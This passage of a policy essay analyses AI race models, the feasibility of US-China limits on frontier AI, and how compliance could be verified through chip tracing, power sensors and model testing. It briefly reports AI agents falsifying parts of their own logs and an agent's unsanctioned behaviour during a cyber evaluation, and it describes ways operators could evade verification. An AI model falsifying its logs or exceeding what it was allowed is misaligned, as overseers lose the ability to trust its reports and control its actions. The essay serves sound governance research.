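The 2013 model also limits how bad a disaster can be. At the highest enmity it is no worse than a rival's success, which leaves out the possibility that worries many people most. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove this cap. They give racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and let governments consider catastrophe much worse than defeat. Four situations can follow:

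- Both countries pause out of self-interest.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in a stag hunt.
- The leader pauses, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going.

As both countries come to see losing control of AI as more damaging, pausing becomes the better choice for each. Roussel and colleagues think this perception is growing, but much of their evidence comes from opinion polls and open letters, and poll respondents don't run national AI programmes. One co-author is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

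Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research proceeds at a steady rate, and both risk ruin if either gets too far ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back, even without a treaty, when it is high. At intermediate risk both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs may depend on the firms' expectations. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

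Some researchers find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Not knowing what rivals are doing may make a race less intense when nobody has agreed to limit it, but once there is an agreement, each side needs to know whether the other is complying. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

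People don't always reason like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a player's own risk of loss, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk don't fully explain them. Unsafe choices in this game raised only the player's own risk, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the rival. That could make real governments more careful, or tempt each to rely on the other to be careful.

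### If China stays outside

The number of countries in an agreement matters less than whether it includes those that could build the most dangerous systems first. According to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. Estimates for China vary with what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total.

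An agreement among the whole G7, including the United States, would cover most of the world's AI computing power. But China's best models are much closer to the American ones than its share of chips suggests. Stanford University found that the top US model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to MeriTalk, an American technology news site. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the lead at three to six months, widening to nine after new American restrictions in November. These figures compare each country's best models, open or closed, so China's open-weight models trail the best American ones by at least as much.

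The follower in Gan's model, six months behind the leader, is therefore a reasonable stand-in for China. It gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, so it slows down when the leader stops and needs a year to catch up. In his calibration, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A one-year pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent from a one-year pause by both. By these estimates, a G7 pause would be well worth having even without China.

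But if the leader keeps pausing alone after the first year, the follower overtakes it. A two-year pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures also assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country safely completes the transition. If each country has to complete the transition safely for itself, the risk is 79 percent even with the two-year joint pause.

The effect of a G7 limit also depends on its design. Gan finds that a ceiling on the monthly risk from the leader's own models would raise the global risk from 80 to 97 percent if the follower kept racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up. A rule that allots 5 percent of the leader's computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

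### If the United States stays outside

An agreement without the United States would achieve much less, even with China in it, because most of the world's AI computing power would be outside the limit. The other G7 members could add little. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025. In the race model, precautions by countries that are unlikely to win hardly affect the risk.

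Chinese restraint might still take some pressure off American developers, but companies such as OpenAI and Google would keep competing with each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs and finds that when one holds back, the others slow down only partly. One lab's restraint therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. Something similar is likely true of countries.

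The smallest agreement that could limit frontier development for more than about a year therefore seems to be one between the United States and China. Other countries could strengthen it by refusing to host data centres for companies that want to escape the limit.

### Lessons from the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a limit can fail even when one side keeps it. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing, partly under cover of a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

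The lack of inspectors made cheating easy, and getting caught had few consequences. The United States accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk in 1980, but the Soviet programme continued. Members can take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States also wasn't going to restart its own programme, which it had given up because it didn't want the weapons. In terms of the worked example, a cheat who was caught lost far less than the full 3.

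AI could have a similar problem. A threat to resume racing deters the other side only if they believe it. Gan finds that at the 80 percent risk in his scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart an extremely dangerous race, so at first no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. A government that wants to deter cheating may therefore need a milder response, such as cutting off chips or trade.

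AI differs from biological weapons in two ways. Cheating should be easier to detect, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre with its own power supply, whereas a weapons laboratory can hide inside a vaccine factory. But the temptation to cheat would be far greater, because advanced AI could bring both wealth and military power. The military value of biological weapons was always doubtful, and the Soviet Union still took a considerable risk for a weapon it might never have dared to use.

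### The Montreal Protocol and its trade rules

The Montreal Protocol had a different problem with countries that stayed out and kept selling ozone-destroying chemicals. From 1990 its members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they later extended the ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined closed another market to non-members, which made staying out more expensive. South Korea, a growing exporter of such goods, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade rules.

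Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries a reason to join and comply. An AI agreement could do this by letting members sell chips, cloud computing and AI services freely to each other but not to outsiders. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members by joining, but China can't end the American chip restrictions by accepting a safety limit.

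The method may not work as well for AI. Manufacturers soon had substitutes for the banned chemicals, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more refrigerants. The United States also supported the protocol from the start. If it stayed out of an AI agreement, the members would be trying to punish the country that supplies most of their advanced AI. Outsiders can also get round trade rules. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Open-weight models are even harder to stop, because people can download them from another country.

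### A lead instead of a limit

Some people in the industry and in Washington think a secure lead over China is a better route to safety than a shared limit. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend a few months on testing without falling behind.

Anthropic is the best-known supporter of this view. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in computing power makes this possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democratic countries should slow development and use an extra year or two to make AI safer, without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei supports safety talks with China, but with export controls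 in place. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

The race model supports this view. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team that is 0.2 ahead has a safety level of only 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the risk falls to 40 percent.

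A lead may even help an agreement last. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and no agreement could start at his baseline monitoring cost. Export controls that preserve the gap would give the leader more time to respond to cheating, but they could give China less reason to sign. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of 50 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19.

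In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. China's first response to Amodei's September essay was not encouraging. The essay asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and the Chinese government dismissed it as a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

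A national lead over China doesn't give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI, so neither can safely slow down just because Chinese companies are half a year behind. Gan's three labs take 18 months to complete the most dangerous stage when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to suit all of them. Amodei accepts this, and wants governments to help companies in democratic countries set a common pace. Using the lead to slow down therefore also requires a shared limit, at least among American companies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that even a limit on all democracies would be too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes.

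The United States can extend its lead in AI and work towards an agreement with China at the same time for a while. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Washington think tank IFP, favours extending the lead to buy time and gain bargaining power. It also calls for the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. This seems more sensible than relying on a lead alone, provided Washington is eventually willing to give up part of that lead in a deal.

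### Evidence that would settle the argument

The most useful thing to know is whether each government thinks losing the race would be worse than losing control of AI. Speeches are weak evidence of this because they are also bargaining moves. Stronger evidence would be a government keeping a powerful model from its own armed forces because nobody could show that it was controllable. If both governments did such things, the race would look more like a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too, and a modest agreement might hold.

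The new American restrictions also test how much Chinese models depend on American technology. Besides limiting rented chips, Washington and the AI companies acted in November against smuggling and against training on American models' outputs, according to Parekh. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that would suggest they depend heavily on American technology and that the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead. If the gap stays at a few months, the lead allows only a short pause, and the case for including China in a limit becomes stronger.

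Researchers should also find out what developers do when they are ahead, because a longer lead won't make anyone safer if companies use it only to build the next model sooner. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could record how often a comfortable lead results in a delayed release or more safety research.

Both sides also assume that extra time reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the later risk at any given level of capability by almost two-thirds, but he fitted that figure to a scenario rather than measuring it. If a year of work on current models made the next ones only slightly easier to control, neither a one-year lead nor a one-year pause would be enough.

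## Could compliance be checked across borders?

In the easiest version of the cheating example, a limit needs only about a 25 percent chance of detection to hold. Even that may be hard to achieve when the data centres are on a rival's territory, its army owns some of the chips and its best models are secret.

### What an inspector would need to confirm

An inspector might need to confirm that no training run exceeded an agreed size, that a model passed agreed tests before its release, or that a developer reported its accidents. Each requires different evidence. A power meter can help show how much training took place, but not whether an AI agent got into a hospital's files.

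*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check what a developer declares, including how it trained a model and how the model did in tests. They also have to rule out undeclared work, whether in spare hours at a known data centre or at a hidden one. Thorough tests of a declared model are of little use if the developer has trained a more dangerous one elsewhere.

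Most research focuses on the size of training runs, because large runs leave physical traces. Size is only a stand-in for danger, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it because the better alternative, international approval of a developer's case that its system is safe, is hard to specify while AI safety is poorly understood.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

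Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, the size at which California's law begins to treat a model as frontier AI. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. The run then takes:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

With 30,000 chips, the run would take about 96 days. The chips would draw around 30 megawatts continuously, about as much as 25,000 American homes, and would need large outdoor cooling equipment. A cheat could use 3,000 chips instead, but the run would take more than two and a half years, and the model would probably be out of date by the end.

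A lower limit is much harder to police. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a specified size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table uses the same assumptions as the example.

| Limit in operations | Chip-days | Chips needed to reach it in 96 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
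| 10^24 | 29,000 | 300 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 3,000 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 30,000 | 30 MW |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 300,000 | 300 MW |

As algorithms improve, the useful limit moves down this table. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match the 10^26 model with 3,750 chips in the same 96 days. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would cover smaller buildings.

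Developers can also split a training run across several sites. If a run used ten sites with 3,000 chips each, each site would draw only about 3 MW. Training across distant sites is slower because the chips have to exchange results over ordinary networks, but methods that need less communication are reducing the slowdown.

Heavy use of a model after training also weakens the test. A developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies, and neither counts towards a limit on training. The developer can also improve the model with a modest amount of extra training. One of the eight proposals, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore separately bans using more than 10^23 operations to modify an existing model. Thirty chips could perform that many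 operations in about three months, and satellites would not detect them.

### Tracing chips and finding data centres

Advanced AI chips are easier to trace than most goods because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. An international registry could record each new chip's movement from the factory to a data centre. No such registry exists, but export licences, sales records and company accounts already contain part of this information.

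Using public sources, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for more than thirty runs like the one in the example, if somebody could gather them in one place. Investigators also can't tell from ownership records what a chip is being used for.

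Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

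Electricity records help confirm a suspicion that a site is a data centre, but an inspector needs the utility's cooperation to see them. A steady 10 MW load could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide as many as 100,000 chips, over three times what the example needs, by putting them inside an existing factory and disguising the cooling. They say this estimate is very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than civilian researchers can, but they are unlikely to reveal that they can.

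### Inspectors and devices inside the data centre

Inspectors with access to a data centre could count its chips, install cameras and check that nobody removes chips. Nuclear and chemical inspectors do similar work, so this needs little new technology, but no country admits foreign inspectors to its AI data centres today. Counting chips also wouldn't show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

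The crude solution is to switch the chips off, as would happen under the draft treaty whenever the available checks can't give enough assurance. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, which matters politically because few governments would turn off services that their hospitals and banks depend on.

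Engineers are working on three kinds of device that could distinguish permitted from forbidden work:

- **Features inside the chip** could keep a protected log of the programs it ran. Both governments would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its chips, which the company denied, so that trust is in short supply.
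- **Network taps** could copy the data that passes between chips, for a secure computer to compare with the declared work.
- **Sensors** could measure power use from outside the chip and show how much work it could have done.

A developer would still have to prove its declarations are true. It could save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random and rerun them on a computer that both sides trust. If the declared data don't turn one saved copy into the next, the declaration is false. Inspectors would also add up the declared work and compare it with the sensor readings. If a site had the power to do 10^26 operations and its owner could account for only 6 × 10^25, inspectors would ask the owner to explain the rest.

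A recent experiment suggests that the sensors could work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a measuring coil around the supply cable of an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, and it still flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated forbidden training with permitted use, the model detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

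The monitor produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 30,000 chips would produce about 80,000 false alarms a day, so a real system would have to combine their readings. The more serious weakness is that an operator can secretly train a model while inspectors make the first recording of "permitted" work, which would cause the monitor to classify training as permitted. Inspectors would have to control that recording themselves.

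Checking that a data centre runs only existing models is easier than checking that its training stays below a limit. Some researchers want to develop the easier check first, since it could support a complete pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against developing only this check. Governments may well prefer a deal that lets some training continue, which would require the harder check.

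Companies could start with their own records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much computing power goes to research and how much to customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a determined cheater could defeat the basic version, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, twice as many as the example run needs. The method could therefore show that a company had moved most of its computing power away from research, but not that it had avoided every forbidden run.

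Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the devices on and around chips until engineers make substantial progress. Gan models a verified pause from a plan in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and stop frontier development in 2035. That schedule would leave time to build and attack prototypes of the devices, if someone funds the work.

### When Britain tested OpenAI's models

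Independent model evaluation is the most developed method of checking compliance, and governments already use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its latest results, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), are an example of one state examining another country's technology.

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The results may somewhat overstate the models' abilities, because the network had no active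 defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the level at which a model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release, with access to a version on which OpenAI had switched off the safeguards. AISI said its results supported the rating, so a foreign government had checked a company's statement about its own model.

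The case also shows that such tests depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI agreed to provide the model and chose which version to hand over, and AISI had no power to delay the release. AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. A test can prove that a model can hack a network, but not that it can't, because a better-equipped tester might succeed where another failed. Testing also carries some risk. AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber evaluations.

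Britain could not do the same with a secret Chinese model. It can test China's open-weight models without permission, which is one advantage of open release, though releasing weights otherwise makes limits harder to enforce. AISI's evaluations in 2025 found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and later tests found a smaller gap.

### The international testing network

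Government testers can compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024, and AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, the network's members dropped "safety institutes" from its name around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, when Britain became coordinator. They now concentrate on the science of evaluation. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), said that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". This is normal for a government agency, but a rival country would not accept the network as a neutral inspector.

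The network has carried out three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the February exercise, members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The July exercise covered AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and Britain led both exercises. AISI's list of participants in the July exercise doesn't include the United States, although Japan AISI counts ten countries.

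The main results were reports on how to test models, which the network's members followed with a document on best practice. The reports did not certify any model as safe or unsafe, but they are useful preparation for an agreement, because two laboratories that give the same model different scores can't enforce a shared threshold. The Paris Call's proposed repository of test results would face the same problem. But agreeing on methods among ten friendly members is much easier than agreeing on them with China, and the network has no right to demand a model from anyone.

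### Whistleblowers and unreported accidents

Physical checks do little to show whether a developer reported its accidents. Most of the evidence is in the company's own logs, and OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their logs in July 2026. An inspector's other sources are victims who notice something and employees who talk.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology. They also recommend staff interviews and national intelligence work. They can't say how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. California's law protects whistleblowers at AI companies, but an engineer who reported a violation at an American or Chinese military laboratory would take a much greater risk.

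The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for AI, where a warning that arrived years late would be almost useless. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments had no detailed inside account of it until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Its great expansion had begun about fifteen years earlier.

### How much can a country reveal?

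In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the inspectors might also have been spies. The Partial Test Ban Treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that AI faces the same conflict between showing compliance and protecting secrets, and that AI makes it worse because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same measurements.

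Some checks reveal much less sensitive information than others. A count of chips shows how much computing power a country has. A power reading might also reveal when a company started a large training run, which its competitors would like to know. Network taps capture far more sensitive data, possibly including the model itself. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model learns what it can do without being able to copy it.

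Engineers hope to reduce the exposure of sensitive data by analysing it on site. A device that both governments had vetted could examine the data there and send out only a result, such as "matches the declaration". Cryptographic proofs could do something similar in software. More than 100 researchers discussed such methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, but none of the methods is ready for use against a hostile state.

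Rivals have accepted substantial disclosure before. Under the START I treaty, Washington and Moscow shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. Disclosure is riskier with AI, because a stolen copy of a model's weights is the weapon itself, while flight data doesn't give anyone a missile. Military data centres would be even harder to inspect. Governments might let inspectors count and seal the chips there, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon or the Chinese army letting the other side examine the programs running on them.

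### The nuclear comparison

People who cite nuclear inspections as a model for AI often confuse two systems, according to Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, which resembles checking what a declared data centre does. Arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons, either through intrusive visits or only from a distance. Both systems rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons from a warhead, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has an equivalent measurement for a dangerous model. Chips can be monitored like uranium up to a point, but model weights can be emailed across a border. Panda finds that politics obstructed nuclear verification more than technology did, but still wants the technical work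 done early. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before their governments had ratified limits on such tests. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try out sensors on a small shared cluster without waiting for a treaty.

### Which red lines are checkable?

The table applies these methods to limits on use, behaviour and development. The estimates for the next few years assume that governments pay for the research and let inspectors in.

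| Possible limit | Can a rival check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared data centre above about 10 MW | Largely, now | Deliberate concealment |
| All chips at a declared site stay off | Now, with inspectors | No country admits them yet |
| No release of a model that shows a listed dangerous ability in tests | Now, if testers get access | A failed test doesn't prove the ability is absent |
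| Declared data centres only run existing models | Perhaps within a few years | Tampering with sensors |
| No training run above 10^26 operations at declared sites | Perhaps within a few years, probably later than the previous check | False declarations; better algorithms |
| Developers report every serious accident | Only in part | Depends on logs, victims and whistleblowers |
| No research into forbidden methods | No reliable method | A few people and a small number of chips may be enough |
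| No system that people could lose control of | No known method | Nobody knows what would count as proof |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | No known method that states would accept | The software is among their closest secrets |

Checking compliance with a ban on AI research is a problem even for specialists who want such a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to do it, and acknowledges that publishing them could also help people evade the ban.

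The United States and China have come closer to accepting the nuclear red line than any other, but an outsider has almost no way to check compliance with it. Even if a government showed inspectors its launch system, it could change the software after they left. The pledge may still be worth having, because a country gains little by secretly handing its own launch decision to a machine. Both governments would be far more tempted to cheat on a training limit, so neither is likely to rely on one until inspections work.
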